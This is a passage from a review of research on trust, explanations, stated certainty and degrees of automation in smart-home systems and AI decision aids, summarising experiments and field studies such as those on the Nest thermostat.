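This fits a home quite well. On an ordinary day, a heating system mostly does what its occupants expect, and explaining it would do little for their trust. When the feverish occupant's lamps go out, an explanation could matter a great deal. An experiment that averages over expected and unexpected events may therefore find almost no effect, although explanations help on the few occasions when people need them. The drop at the highest level is harder to interpret. Students who saw the raw marks may have been confused, or they may have discovered that the adjustment had lowered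 their marks. If so, they had a reason to trust the system less, and the low rating would be a success of transparency, at least for calibration.

*Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) only weakly supports the idea of a middle level. It compares three designs for a robot that explains how it avoids obstacles. The design that balanced detail about the surroundings with clarity had the highest ratings throughout. People judged it more dependable than one of the alternatives, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Its advantages in usefulness and satisfaction remained significant, but only against one of the other two designs.

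In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), by contrast, the same 34 people checked program code with the help of an AI under three conditions. Average trust was 3.99 with full explanations, 3.77 with a different format and 3.41 without any. The effect was far larger than in Pat's smart home, as the conditions accounted for about a fifth of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between people. Code reviewers are used to reading detail and expect to do so as part of the task, unlike someone who wants to know why her radiator is cold.

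*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) examines how explanations affect trust in BDI agents, which are programs that choose actions based on stored beliefs, desires and intentions. Online participants read scenarios about two autonomous systems and rated their agreement with "I trust the autonomous system" on a seven-point scale. Some received a full explanation of the system's choice, some a shorter, contrastive explanation that covered only why it chose one option over another, and some no explanation. There was some evidence that people preferred contrastive explanations and trusted the system more when given them. But explanations in general had no clear benefit, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none.

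### What the studies add up to

Single experiments disagree this much partly because they are small and test different things. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies of AI in general and found a positive correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable a system is and how much people trust it, where 0 would mean no connection and 1 a perfect one.

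A correlation of 0.2 is weak. If perceived explainability and trust both follow a bell curve, about 56 per cent of users in the upper half for explainability will also be in the upper half for trust, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated. A small study could easily miss such a correlation. Among 46 people, the number who received the explanation of the contact-tracing app, it would usually fail to reach statistical significance, so that null result doesn't contradict the meta-analysis.

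The studies behind the average vary widely, and the average doesn't show whether explanations increase trust. Some studies randomly assigned explanations, so a difference in trust must come from the explanations. Others asked people both how explainable a system was and how much they trusted it. In those studies, the influence could run the other way, since people who like a product tend to rate its other qualities generously too.

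*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 27 articles on tasks in which people sort cases into categories with an AI's help. It expresses each effect as a standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual scores. People with explained AI advice did better than people without AI by 0.52, but better than people with the same advice without explanations by only 0.09, with a margin of error from 0.01 to 0.16. At a difference of 0.09, a randomly chosen person with explained advice would do better than a randomly chosen person with unexplained advice about 52 or 53 times in a hundred.

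Even this estimate may be too high. Haag rated the studies by their risk of bias, based on criteria such as whether they described how they assigned people to groups. The effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those with a low risk, which is not distinguishable from zero. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Counterfactual explanations, which did well on satisfaction and trust in 2022, had an estimated effect on accuracy of −0.02.

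Haag didn't combine results on trust, but accuracy gives some evidence about calibration, because people who accept good advice and reject bad advice get more answers right. If explanations generally helped people do that, accuracy should have risen by more than a few hundredths of a standard deviation. Explanations could still help in some settings without raising accuracy much, because when the AI is nearly always right there is little bad advice to reject.

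### Relying on the system when it is right

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues offer a reason why the average is so close to zero. They had 200 people sort items into price categories, first alone and then with an AI's recommendation. Half of them also saw which features had influenced the recommendation. The researchers counted how often people switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one, and how often they gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. A household example of the second change would be a man who correctly remembers shutting the bathroom window, but decides he must have forgotten when the system reports it open based on a drop in room temperature.

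Explanations had two opposite effects on these harmful switches. They made the AI seem more transparent, and people who found it more transparent were directly less likely to adopt its wrong answers. But these people also thought the AI more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with more harmful switches. Explanations had no comparable effects on the helpful switches. Matschak and colleagues controlled who saw explanations but not how competent people thought the AI was, so the link from explanation through trust to harmful switches is plausible but partly correlational.

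*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) rejects the assumption that explanations calibrate trust. It cites research in which people took explanations as a general sign of competence instead of judging each by its content, so having any explanation increased their reliance on the AI. It also cites a finding that when the AI was wrong, people did best under the conditions they liked and trusted least. If this also holds in smart homes, the design that best protects people from AI errors could score lower on user confidence.

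Explanations can reduce reliance on wrong AI suggestions, but this seems to depend largely on whether people can check an explanation with less effort than it takes to do the task themselves. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an experiment in which people had to find the right exit from a maze with an AI's suggestion. Turn-by-turn directions didn't reduce reliance on wrong suggestions at any level of difficulty, because following them was as much work as solving the maze. Other participants saw the suggested path as a coloured line that stopped or changed colour where it ran into a wall, so they could spot a mistake at a glance. This reduced reliance on wrong suggestions in hard mazes, but no explanation made a difference in easy ones, since people could just look for themselves.

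By this reasoning, some explanations should work well in homes because residents can easily check them. A woman who has been lying on the sofa can check "No movement since three o'clock" without effort. Checking a report that the pipe under the sink is dry "because the sensor reads zero" means emptying the cupboard and feeling the pipe, and few people will do that when the explanation sounds reasonable.

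Another approach, *cognitive forcing*, makes people think before they accept an answer. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two studies in which people received a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. The partial explanations reduced reliance on incorrect suggestions. This approach suits tasks that people have sat down to do. A household wouldn't put up for long with a thermostat that gave partial explanations and left people to work out the rest, though it might accept them from a system that was about to lock a door.

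Explanations may also work as training. In *Knowing (not) to know*, researchers paid experts to make predictions, any of which they could hand over to an AI. Some experts first received explanations of the logic behind the AI's predictions, and their confidence then matched their actual performance better. Such calibrated trust in oneself matters for reliance because whether to delegate a task depends on how good both the person and the machine are at it.

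Only one of these experiments involved a household device that might be wrong. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), 176 people watched a video of a family healthcare robot that advised someone to take medicine at a different time from the one the person remembered. The robot's transparency and sociability were each either higher or lower. Participants who saw the less transparent robot mostly assumed that the person had misremembered, while those who saw the more transparent one were more likely to suspect an outside cause, such as another household member having changed the robot's information.

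Transparency thus gave people a better idea of what might have gone wrong, yet many still sided with the robot, even some who suspected a malfunction or interference. However, they were judging a stranger's memory from a short clip. Someone who remembers setting her own medicine schedule has evidence that a viewer lacks, and might be harder to persuade that she is mistaken.

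## Experiments on stated certainty, errors and degree of automation

Viewers of the healthcare robot had to guess how likely it was to be wrong. A system can instead show its stated certainty, which is its own estimate of how likely it is to be right. Many learned models already produce this estimate. In 2005, Antifakos and colleagues tested whether showing it changes how much people rely on a system.

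### A phone that chooses its own ringing mode

In one experiment, fourteen students in Zurich imagined a phone that senses its owner's situation and chooses between silence, vibration, ringing and loud ringing. They watched five-second films of 30 everyday situations, such as sitting in a tram, buying chewing gum at a kiosk or attending a lecture. For each film, they marked on a scale from "no" to "yes" whether they would check the mode the phone had chosen. A message showed them the mode only after they had answered.

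The phone wasn't real, and the software took the mode that the participant had earlier said she preferred for that situation and altered it by an amount that depended on a simulated certainty of 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. Participants saw every film at all three levels in each of two rounds, one with an on-screen bar showing the certainty and one without it.

With the bar, participants were less inclined to check at 0.9 and 0.7 and, if anything, slightly more inclined to check at 0.5. Antifakos and colleagues concluded that people rely on the system more when they can see its certainty, which suggests more trust.

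But a bar stuck at 0.9 would probably have reduced checking even further, which would not have been an improvement. More interestingly, checking came to depend on the phone's certainty. Without the bar, participants couldn't tell a film at 0.5 from the same film at 0.9, because they answered before they saw the phone's choice. With the bar, they were more willing to check when the phone was more likely to be wrong. Lee and See would call this better resolution, and it is closer to calibration than to a general rise in trust.

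The published test statistics support this reading. Partial eta squared is the share of variation that an effect explains after setting aside the other effects. It is about 0.28 for the overall drop in checking and 0.52 for the way the bar's effect changed with the certainty. Both are well below the 0.91 for the type of situation, as participants were much more willing to check in lectures and libraries than in trams.

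The results also hint that participants without the bar acted as if the phone's certainty lay between 0.5 and 0.7, since the bar left checking roughly unchanged at 0.5 and lowered it at 0.7. The true average was 0.7, so these participants may have trusted the phone slightly too little, and the bar may have partly corrected this. With 14 participants and three levels, this is only a guess.

### When a check is worth the trouble

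Whether less checking is an improvement depends on how bad mistakes are and how much trouble checks are, and the experiment didn't set either. Suppose an unnoticed mistake causes 10 units of annoyance, a check causes 2, and a check always catches the mistake. At a certainty of c, leaving the phone alone causes 10 × (1 − c) units on average, which is more than the 2 units from checking whenever c is below 0.8.

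| Certainty | Average cost without a check | Cost of a check | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | Check |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2 | Check |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2 | Leave it |

If the three certainty levels are equally common, a user who never checks loses 3 per situation on average, and one who always checks loses 2. Neither needs to see the certainty. A user who sees it and checks only at 0.5 and 0.7 loses (2 + 2 + 1)/3, or about 1.67, so seeing the certainty reduces the average loss by a sixth compared with always checking.

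By this standard, the participants were right to check less at 0.9 and wrong to check less at 0.7. But if a mistake costs only 4, which may be more realistic for a phone that rings in a tram, leaving the phone alone at 0.7 has an expected cost of 1.2, and checking less makes sense there too. A check is worthwhile when 1 − c is greater than the cost of the check divided by the cost of the mistake. A single warning threshold therefore can't suit both the tram and the lecture.

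The saving also depends on the bar being accurate. Suppose the phone is right only 70 per cent of the time when the bar shows 0.9. The careful user still skips the check there, and her average loss in those cases is 3 instead of 1. Her overall average rises to (2 + 2 + 3)/3, or about 2.33, so she would have done better to ignore the bar and check everything. In the experiment, the software set the certainty first and then altered the phone's choice to match. A real phone has to estimate its certainty, and the estimate can be wrong.

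### Playing for points

An experiment from the previous year did penalise mistakes. In *Evaluating the Effects of Displaying Uncertainty in Context-Aware Applications*, Antifakos, Schwaninger and Schiele gave 24 students a memory task with unreliable tips. A list of ten numbers between 1 and 20 appeared for 0.2, 0.8 or 3.2 seconds, and the students then ticked the numbers they thought had been on it. The program gave tips by marking numbers in red. It marked each number from the list with probability p and every other number with probability 1 − p, where p was 0.6, 0.75 or 0.9. One group gained two points for a correct tick and lost one for a wrong tick, while the other group gained one and lost two.

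Half of the 20 numbers are on the list, so a red number is on it with probability p. Take a student in the second group who remembers nothing. Each red number she ticks earns her p − 2(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is above two thirds. There are ten red numbers on average, so ticking them all would lose her 2 points when p is 0.6, but gain her 2.5 at 0.75 and 7 at 0.9. If she knows the quality of each tip, she can ignore the poor ones; otherwise she has to treat tips of all three qualities alike.

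When the program showed the quality of its tips, students ticked more correct numbers. The gain was greatest when the tips were good and the students had very little time to read the list. The number of wrong ticks didn't change reliably overall. So much of the benefit came from people making fuller use of good tips, which fits the tentative finding from the phone experiment that people underrate an aid when they don't know how good it is.

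The design may have exaggerated the benefit of displaying the quality, though. When students saw the quality, it stayed the same for 30 tips in a row, and when they didn't, it changed at random from one tip to the next, so some of the gain could come from getting used to an aid of constant quality. A second experiment replicated the main findings with people who packed numbered sensor nodes into a cardboard box, while software inferred from light sensors what they had packed.

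### Low certainty and a correct action

In 2011 the two developers of the Intelligibility Toolkit tested whether explanations could do harm when an application has very low certainty about its actions. Their large controlled study used two applications, one that responded to location and one that responded to sound, with different levels of certainty. Explaining how the application worked improved people's impressions when its certainty was high, but did harm when it behaved appropriately while displaying low certainty. The "why" and "why not" experiments of 2009 couldn't have found this, because their abstract system was never uncertain.

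Suppose a flat's software is 55 per cent sure that the occupant is asleep and silences the doorbell, and she is in fact asleep. If she is told only that the doorbell was silenced, she sees a correct decision, whereas the figure shows her that the software was barely more sure than not. She then thinks less of the software, and if the figure is accurate she should, because it will silence the doorbell wrongly on nearly half of such occasions. Showing the figure may therefore harm the application's image while making her trust better calibrated.

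A display that understated the software's reliability would do harm. If the software is right 95 per cent of the time when it shows 55 per cent, people will distrust a good system and get up to check the doorbell unnecessarily. A rating of the application can't distinguish this case from one in which the low figure is accurate. Researchers would need to know how often the software was right at each figure it showed.

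People may also respond to the same transparency in opposite ways. *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) studied a working system that detects emotions. Transparency made some participants think the system more accurate and others think it less accurate. The average effect in such a case can be close to zero even if transparency changed nearly everyone's mind. Judging by the title, transparency can also make people give up a mental model they were happy with. This lowers their confidence, but it is useful if the model was wrong.

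### A home that overrules its occupants

A certainty figure concerns mistakes that may happen, whereas Halvachi and colleagues staged the mistakes. Their participants moved through a simulated living room in a web browser and used a phone on the screen for small tasks, such as turning on the lamp. The home operated at one of four levels of automation:

- At level 0, it only carried out commands.
- At level 1, it also gave information or suggestions, such as a warning about high energy use.
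- At level 2, it proposed actions and waited for the user to accept or reject them.
- At level 3, it acted without asking or telling her.

The home also intervened either rarely or often, and it conflicted with the user either rarely or often. In a strong conflict, it did the opposite of what she had just done, such as turning off the lights she had turned on, to save energy. In a weak conflict, it worked against her purpose in some other way, such as raising the blinds after she had turned off the lights for a nap. Participants then filled in the trust questionnaire by Jian and colleagues.

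Average trust was 6.30 with few conflicts and 5.70 with many. The level of automation mattered more, though trust didn't rise or fall steadily with it:

| Level | Average trust | Compared with level 0, few conflicts | Compared with level 0, many conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, commands only | 6.71 | | |
| 1, suggestions | 5.12 | Lower | Lower |
| 2, asks first | 6.35 | Lower | No reliable difference |
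| 3, acts alone | 5.83 | No reliable difference | Lower |

When there were few errors, people trusted the home that asked first less than one with no automation. When there were many, they trusted those two about equally and the home that acted alone less. As with the choice about checking the phone, having to confirm everything is a nuisance if the home is nearly always right and a safeguard if it is often wrong.

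The home that only made suggestions came last either way. It interrupted people and still left them all the work, and in one version it repeated an energy warning every 30 seconds. High trust at level 0 means little because a home that does nothing unasked gives people hardly anything to distrust. On average, participants rated themselves most willing to use the home that asked first.

The paper's abstract reports that the frequency of automation affected trust, but its analysis shows no such effect. Trust averaged 6.19 with few interventions and 5.82 with many, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

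The small final sample and one of the exclusion rules weaken the study. It collected 324 responses, but the statistics and the table of participants show that only 128 remained, about eight for each of the 16 versions, after the researchers removed careless or suspicious ones. One test for carelessness excluded people whose answers to "I can trust this home" and "I think the home is reliable" differed by more than two points. Some of them may have been careless, but others may reasonably have thought the home was reliable without trusting it.

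The instructions also warned participants that the home might refuse commands it classed as conflicting. People tolerate a fault better if they know about it beforehand, so an unannounced conflict in a real home could do more damage than these figures suggest.

### Asking first or acting first in an emergency

In *The House That Saves Me?* (Henkel, Haesler and colleagues, 2025), 48 people each spent about 45 minutes in a small building with motorised windows and a sliding door. They sorted coloured cubes as a stand-in for housework while the house warned them of a gas leak, intense heat, a power cut and dry soil in a flowerpot. For a third of the participants, the house only gave advice. For another third, it announced what it would do and gave them 30 seconds to stop it by pressing a button. For the rest, it acted at once, and they could press the button to undo the action.

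Participants wanted more automation in dangerous situations than in everyday life. The level of automation they experienced made no reliable difference to their stress, and its effect on their sense of control depended on the danger. In the gas leak, people felt more in control when the house acted at once than when it waited 30 seconds, but in the heat they felt more in control when it waited.

This fits Bellotti and Edwards's view that control means getting the outcome one wants without much effort, though it would be odd if control meant making the decision oneself. Nearly everyone wanted the windows shut against gas, so shutting them immediately gave people what they wanted. Many disagreed with opening the door and all the windows in response to heat, and the 30 seconds gave them a chance to prevent it.

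Sixteen people, four of them from the first study, then watched films of the same warnings and gave interviews. Some had assumed that the heat was outside and that open windows would let it in. The spoken warning mentioned only "very high temperatures", without saying where, so a fuller message might have settled their objection, though not that of a woman who saw open doors and windows as a security risk.

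The interviewees also chose how long the house should wait before acting, so that they could cancel. The median was 7.5 seconds for closing the windows when the house detects a possible fire, two minutes for turning on the sprinklers, and 24 hours for ordering a new air filter. Answers for the sprinklers ranged from no delay to 15 minutes.

Deciding when to turn on the sprinklers is harder than deciding when to close the windows, because doing it by mistake causes more damage. Suppose the probability of a fire is p, acting on a real fire saves S, and acting on a false alarm costs D. Acting is better than doing nothing when p × S > (1 − p) × D, or p > D/(D + S). If sprinklers would save 45,000 euros in a fire and ruin 5,000 euros' worth of furniture in a false alarm, the house should turn them on once the probability of a fire passes 10 per cent. Closing the windows by mistake does almost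 no harm, so the house should close them at the slightest suspicion of fire.

A fire spreads during the two minutes in which somebody could cancel. Eight of the 16 interviewees still preferred a house that acts unless they stop it. One argued for this because she might be lying unconscious on the floor. Five wanted the house to wait for their consent, and three couldn't decide.

In the first study, 37 of 48 people didn't want the house to act entirely by itself, even in warning situations. Henkel and colleagues asked about stress, interruption and control rather than trust, but trust came up in the interviews. Some people said false alarms would reduce it, while one woman said they would make her feel safer because they would show that the system was ready to protect her.

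### After a mistake

Antifakos and colleagues cite an experiment by Tiernan and colleagues on notification systems, in which trust didn't recover quickly after one wrong notification. If trust recovers exponentially, as Lee and See report, the losses from frequent mistakes accumulate. Suppose every mistake lowers trust by D, the losses add together, and recovery has a time constant of one week. With one mistake a month, trust almost fully recovers before the next one, so the loss never gets much above D. With one mistake a week, the loss peaks at about 1.6D, and with one a day, at about 7.5D.

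One of Henkel's interviewees lived in a student residence where the shutters moved at six every morning to save energy and woke him up. He called it "simply frustrating and irritating". Each mistake was trivial, but he could do little to prevent the next one.

A system can also lose trust by admitting its limits. Halvachi and colleagues describe a driving-simulator study by Mishler and Chen with 122 participants. Trust in the automation fell after a malfunction, but also after the automation asked the driver to take over. Like a low certainty figure, such a request warns people when they should stop relying on the system. A manufacturer who wanted only high trust ratings would have a reason to leave such requests out.

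In a study by Lyons and colleagues, also described by Halvachi and colleagues, a robot's unexpected behaviour reduced people's trust, but less so when the robot explained its decisions. If people lose trust in a robot because it took a detour around a wet floor, for example, an explanation corrects their mistake. But if a faulty sensor caused the detour, they have good reason to trust the robot less, and a plausible explanation might persuade them otherwise.

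In *Accountability-Aware Design of Voice User Interfaces for Home Appliances*, Kianzad, Kim and colleagues showed 15 people films of a voice-controlled washing machine that always failed to do what its user expected. In one version, the machine chose the programme itself, and in others it recommended programmes, gave instructions or only took commands. People were more satisfied with the more automated versions but held them more accountable for the failure. They held the machine less accountable when it had justified its recommendations.

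The justification did not improve the laundry. It may be fair to blame the user more, since she saw the reasons and made the choice. But a company could also use explanations to shift responsibility for bad advice onto its customers, who would probably accept it.

People's sense of control can be mistaken too. In the main study in *User Involvement in Training Smart Home Agents*, by Sieger, Hermann and colleagues, 30 people taught a small flat to recognise their activities by reporting in an app whenever they started or stopped one, such as reading or making tea. Afterwards the light came on when they repeated one of the activities. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that AI is controllable rose from 4.67 to 5.33, and their belief that they understood it from 4.33 to 5.20.

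In one study, participants trained a smart flat with fake motion sensors while the experimenter turned on the light. The researchers told them this at the end, and the deception was a reasonable way to test an idea before building it. Still, participants felt more in control of AI after training a system that couldn't learn. The study had no comparison group, so some of the change may come from spending an hour thinking about AI. Participants' ratings of the controllability of smart homes hardly changed (5.57 to 5.60).

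The same team had earlier shown 303 people videos of two ways to teach a smart home. In one, the resident announced his activities, and in the other he told the home whether it had acted correctly. Viewers found the second more controllable, even though that home made mistakes. Seeing someone correct a mistake may reassure people more than seeing a home that hasn't made one yet.

### How performance and control compare with transparency

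None of these experiments varied performance, control and transparency in the same home, so any ranking has to compare results across studies. In the simulated home, the level of automation explained about 14 per cent of the variation in trust after setting aside the other effects, its interaction with conflicts explained 16 per cent, and conflicts alone explained only 4 per cent. Explanations accounted for about 0.3 per cent in Pat's smart home and about a fifth among the code reviewers. Atf and Lewis found a correlation of 0.2 between explainability and trust, which corresponds to about 4 per cent of the variation.

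In homes, the degree of control probably matters more to trust than explanations do. It is less clear that performance also matters more than explanations, at least in sessions of a few minutes, where people meet only a handful of mistakes, none with consequences. The phone experiment suggests that the stakes have the biggest influence on whether people rely on a system, and the designer of a home can't do much about the stakes.

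A ranking also separates transparency from performance, although the effect of stated certainty on trust depends on how high the certainty is. A figure of 0.9 made people check the phone less, while low figures damaged the image of the applications that showed them. If a lock is right half the time and shows this, people will, and should, go back to trying the handle.

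## Field studies of people living with smart systems

People who live with a smart system have to decide whether to tolerate its mistakes, work around them or get rid of the system, whereas participants in a browser-based simulation of a living room face mistakes for only a few minutes. Several research groups have studied people living with real systems, over periods from a few weeks to two years.

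### The Nest thermostat

The Nest went on sale in October 2011 as the first mass-market thermostat in the United States that used machine learning. It cost $249, while an ordinary programmable thermostat cost $30 to $40. For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people from 19 American households between February and September 2012. People in ten of the households also kept diaries for three weeks, noting when they came and went, what they changed on the thermostat and how they reacted to it.

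The Nest had two intelligent features. Auto-Schedule turned about a week of manual adjustments into a timetable and kept revising it. Auto-Away switched to an energy-saving temperature when a motion sensor in the wall unit had detected nobody for about two hours.

Most participants liked the Nest thermostat, largely because of its looks and its phone app. One woman had found her old thermostat so confusing that she wore a sweatshirt indoors in summer instead of adjusting it. The intelligent features were less successful. Nine participants, many of whom kept regular hours or steady temperatures, said the Nest had learned their settings well enough, while eight said it hadn't.

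One of the eight participants had been happy with his Nest thermostat in February. When his pregnant daughter later visited, he turned the temperature down because she disliked the heat, and the software treated this as a daily preference. By August he was thinking of uninstalling it, and told the researchers, "I feel like I've lost control over it." The software had recorded his adjustment correctly, but the data didn't show that it was for a guest.

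Participants also couldn't tell how the software worked. One man working at home found that Auto-Away had let the house reach about 80°F (27°C). He turned the feature off but wasn't sure this had solved the problem, so he walked past the thermostat every hour for the next six hours to make sure it registered him. A week later he discovered that the air conditioning had been cooling an empty house all day. He regretted turning Auto-Away off, but left it off because he expected it to fail again.

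The man had the same problem as the feverish occupant, but in a real house. He had good reason to distrust Auto-Away, but he didn't know when it was likely to fail, so he could only accept or reject the whole feature. Another participant thought he had trained Auto-Away to stop working by telling it too often that he was still there. Months later he concluded that the thermostat was in a bad place for detecting people. If he had known from the start what the sensor could detect, he might have realized this sooner.

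Some participants found workarounds. One adjusted his Nest thermostat constantly in the first week because it was fun. When he saw that the resulting schedule was "all over the map", he erased it and limited himself to three changes a day. This worked for a while, but after he deleted some temporary settings from the schedule, the thermostat stopped learning, and he assumed it was his fault. Another man entered his schedule by hand so that the software wouldn't learn from his family, who he thought set the temperature too high or too low.

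Many participants couldn't say whether the Nest saved energy. The clearest savings came from people who watched the record of when their heating or cooling had run. One man saw that his air conditioner was running ten or more hours a day, raised the target temperature by one degree and cut the running time to six or seven hours. But most participants paid less attention to the record once they had settled on a schedule.

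### Three remedies

Yang and Newman suggest three ways to improve such systems. The first, *exception flagging*, lets people mark an adjustment that the software shouldn't learn from. The father could have marked his lower temperature setting as temporary. The software would still learn from everything else, so he wouldn't have to train it deliberately. However, people don't always know at the time that they are making an exception, since a guest who comes for a weekend may stay for a month. They may find exceptions easier to recognise afterwards, but Yang and Newman don't know when a thermostat could reasonably ask them to look back.

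*Incidental intelligibility* means explaining a system in small pieces while people are using it for something else. The idea followed a study in which Nest owners wanted to understand the software only when something went wrong. When somebody turns the dial, a thermostat could show "from now on, 70 degrees on weekday evenings". The user would see how the software had interpreted the change, and could correct it, at the one moment they were looking at the display.

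*Constrained engagement* concerns how much attention a system requires from its users. Yang and Newman think a learning thermostat needs some thoughtful input from time to time, because only the household knows, for example, that guests are coming to dinner. But a home may eventually contain dozens of such systems, so each can take up very little attention. They think the Nest mostly struck this balance, since people enjoyed using it and so kept looking at it.

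These remedies are inferences from what went wrong, and Yang and Newman didn't test them. The case is strongest for exception flagging because it supplies information no sensor in the house could have provided.

### How far one adjustment spreads

Nest's makers didn't publish their algorithm, but a later study used a similar system whose workings are public. For *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024), McAreavey, Liu and colleagues installed a smart radiator valve in ten homes in London and south-west England for seven weeks in early 2023. They collected interviews, diaries, field notes and logs from 18 residents.

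Their software, Squid, set the target temperature according to the price of energy, which could change every half hour. It took the temperature that the residents would want if energy were free and subtracted the number of degrees they would give up for each unit of price. These values started at 22 and 0.245, so at a price of 20 the target was 22 − 0.245 × 20 = 17.1 degrees.

Each time a resident changed the temperature, the software moved the line towards her choice. The line moved further when the variance representing uncertainty about it was larger relative to the variance assumed in people's choices. With Squid's starting values and a price of 20, these variances are 3.8 and about 3.03 respectively, so the line moves 3.8/(3.8 + 3.03), or about 56 per cent, of the way.

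Suppose a resident turns the radiator up to 21 degrees for a guest. The target at the current price rises from 17.1 to about 19.3 degrees. Because the whole line linking price to target temperature moves, the target at a price of 30 also rises, from about 14.7 to 17.8, although nobody has adjusted the valve at that price. The room therefore costs more to heat on other days. With an exception flag, the software could have warmed the room for the guest without moving the line.

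Squid kept a resident's own setting for a limited time before the line took over again. McAreavey and colleagues copied this from SmartThermo, an earlier heating system whose developers had compared three designs in a field study. In one design, an adjustment only trained the software, which frustrated people. They preferred the design that also gave them the temperature they had asked for, even though it lasted only half an hour or an hour. A Nest owner called his thermostat "arrogant" because it changed the temperature he had set for the evening, so a temporary setting might not have satisfied him either.

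Squid's explanations consisted of interactive charts that let residents step through their past adjustments and see how each had moved the line, messages about changes in ordinary language, and a gauge of residents' sensitivity to price. The researchers also simulated attacks by feeding the software false adjustments or prices, to see whether the explanations would help residents notice.

Residents made little use of the explanations, but they seemed to understand the learning feature better than people in earlier studies. Some used the explanations to work out what was wrong during the attacks. Every home had the explanations, so the better understanding could also have come from the simplicity of the software, which had one input and two numbers to learn.

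### Beliefs that survive the evidence

People might learn more from explanations they pass every day without opening an app. For *How it Works* (2007), Tullio, Dey and colleagues put a screen outside each of four managers' offices in a university's human resources department. It showed, on a scale from red to green, how interruptible the manager was. Software estimated this from signs such as typing and talking, after three months of training in which it asked each manager once an hour whether they could be interrupted. Over six weeks, the researchers repeatedly interviewed eight people who reported to these managers and had no background in programming. For half of them, the screen also listed up to three inputs that had contributed most to the current estimate.

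The eight had four different theories of how the system worked:

- Two thought it followed a fixed set of yes-or-no rules.
- Two thought it recognised the manager's current activity and looked up its importance.
- Three thought it compared current activity with the manager's usual level, which was closest to the truth.
- One thought that the manager set the colour by hand.

These theories hardly changed over six weeks. The participant who believed the manager controlled the screen by hand was in the group that saw the inputs, but took them for the manager's reasons for choosing the colour. When the screen was red although the manager was free, this participant assumed she had forgotten to press the key.

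Beliefs about what the system sensed did change: people named about two correct inputs both at the beginning and at the end, but they dropped many of the wrong ones. They did so mostly by watching the system or judging what was plausible, and the list on the screen made no measurable difference. When someone learned of an input from the screen, she had nearly always stopped mentioning it a week later. Watching the system could also mislead people. One participant decided that it didn't use sound, because the colour hadn't changed after she talked with her manager in the office, but sound was one of its main inputs.

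A list of inputs fits any of the four theories, so it is not surprising that it didn't correct the wrong ones. "Talking detected" could be read as a rule, a departure from the average or a manager's excuse. To correct the belief in manual control, the screen would have had to show that software worked out the colour from the manager's earlier answers. Tullio and colleagues likewise recommend explaining how the inputs relate to each other and to the training phase.

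The staff also had little reason to revise their theories, because they could usually tell whether a manager was free by looking at the door and listening for voices. In 43 short surveys completed at the screens, people reported relying on the display to make their decision only nine times.

### From dashboards to exceptions

A smart-home system may stay in a house for ten years, so six weeks is a short time to study one. In *The Catch(es) with Smart Home*, Jakobi, Ogonowski and colleagues (2017) equipped 14 households with smart-home technology and followed them for 18 months. They used a *living lab* approach, in which users take part in several stages of design. They concluded that displays should be flexible because people's demands change, and that setting up a system requires more attention to how the household lives.

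The group's next paper, *Evolving Needs in IoT Control and Accountability* (2018), shows how these demands change. The researchers gave 12 households do-it-yourself smart-home systems for two years and studied how people kept track of what the systems were doing. At first, people looked for detailed information on a web dashboard. Later they preferred phones or unobtrusive displays around the home and paid attention only when something was going wrong, which the researchers call management by exception.

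Abbott, Dev and colleagues, in *Kids, Cats, and Control*, saw a similar decline within five weeks. They sent eight people the same set of lights, sensors, alarm parts and a camera, with a tablet that displayed all the devices on one screen, and interviewed them every week. Participants used the screen less over time, though they wanted notifications about errors. Inconvenience may explain part of the decline, since they had to log in to the tablet and enter a web address to see the screen.

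It makes sense that owners want to see less over time. A new owner needs to see a good deal of the system's behaviour to learn what is normal. After a few months, she learns nothing from a daily report that the heating came on at six. A designer who tested the dashboard for only the first fortnight would overestimate how much people want to see later, and one who asked them only after a year might leave out what newcomers need. A new tenant or partner also has to learn what is normal, even if everyone else in the home has stopped looking at the dashboard.

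Management by exception depends on someone or something noticing the exception. In one Nest household, Auto-Away failed for several days in the hottest week of the summer before anyone discovered that the air conditioning was running in an empty house. The software couldn't have reported this as an error, because its sensors indicated that somebody was at home. It could have reported, for example, that the air conditioner had run twice as long as in the previous week. The software wouldn't have to diagnose a fault to send that message, and the household would know whether the week had been unusual.

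Alerts can mislead as well. Oliveira, Mitchell and May (2019), in *Smart home technology*, describe a couple on holiday who received an automatic email saying their smoke alarm had gone off. They had to ring the fire brigade to find out whether their house had burned down, when in fact the alarm's battery had run out.

The 2018 paper also concludes that a system should explain itself in a way that is socially meaningful rather than technically complete, for instance by relating its actions to people's activities and household routines. The explanation could be "The heating went down when everyone left for school" rather than a list of three sensor readings, a threshold and a rule number. The first is easier to understand and to compare with what happened.

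But it also contains an inference, which may be wrong. If the message were "The lamps went out because you left", the woman on the sofa would see the software's mistake at once, but she would still need the sensor reading to know why it happened and what to change. "The flat seems empty: no movement since three o'clock" gives both the inference and the reading, and is still short.

### Explanations meant to stop people interfering

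In *Explaining smart heating systems to discourage fiddling with optimized behavior*, Stumpf, Skrebe and colleagues wanted explanations to increase trust and reliance so that people would leave the heating system alone, whereas most designers who explain such systems want people to be able to correct them. They worked on a project, funded by two network operators, that installed hybrid heat pumps, which can switch between gas and electricity. The software could heat a home early or late to avoid periods of high demand on the electricity network.

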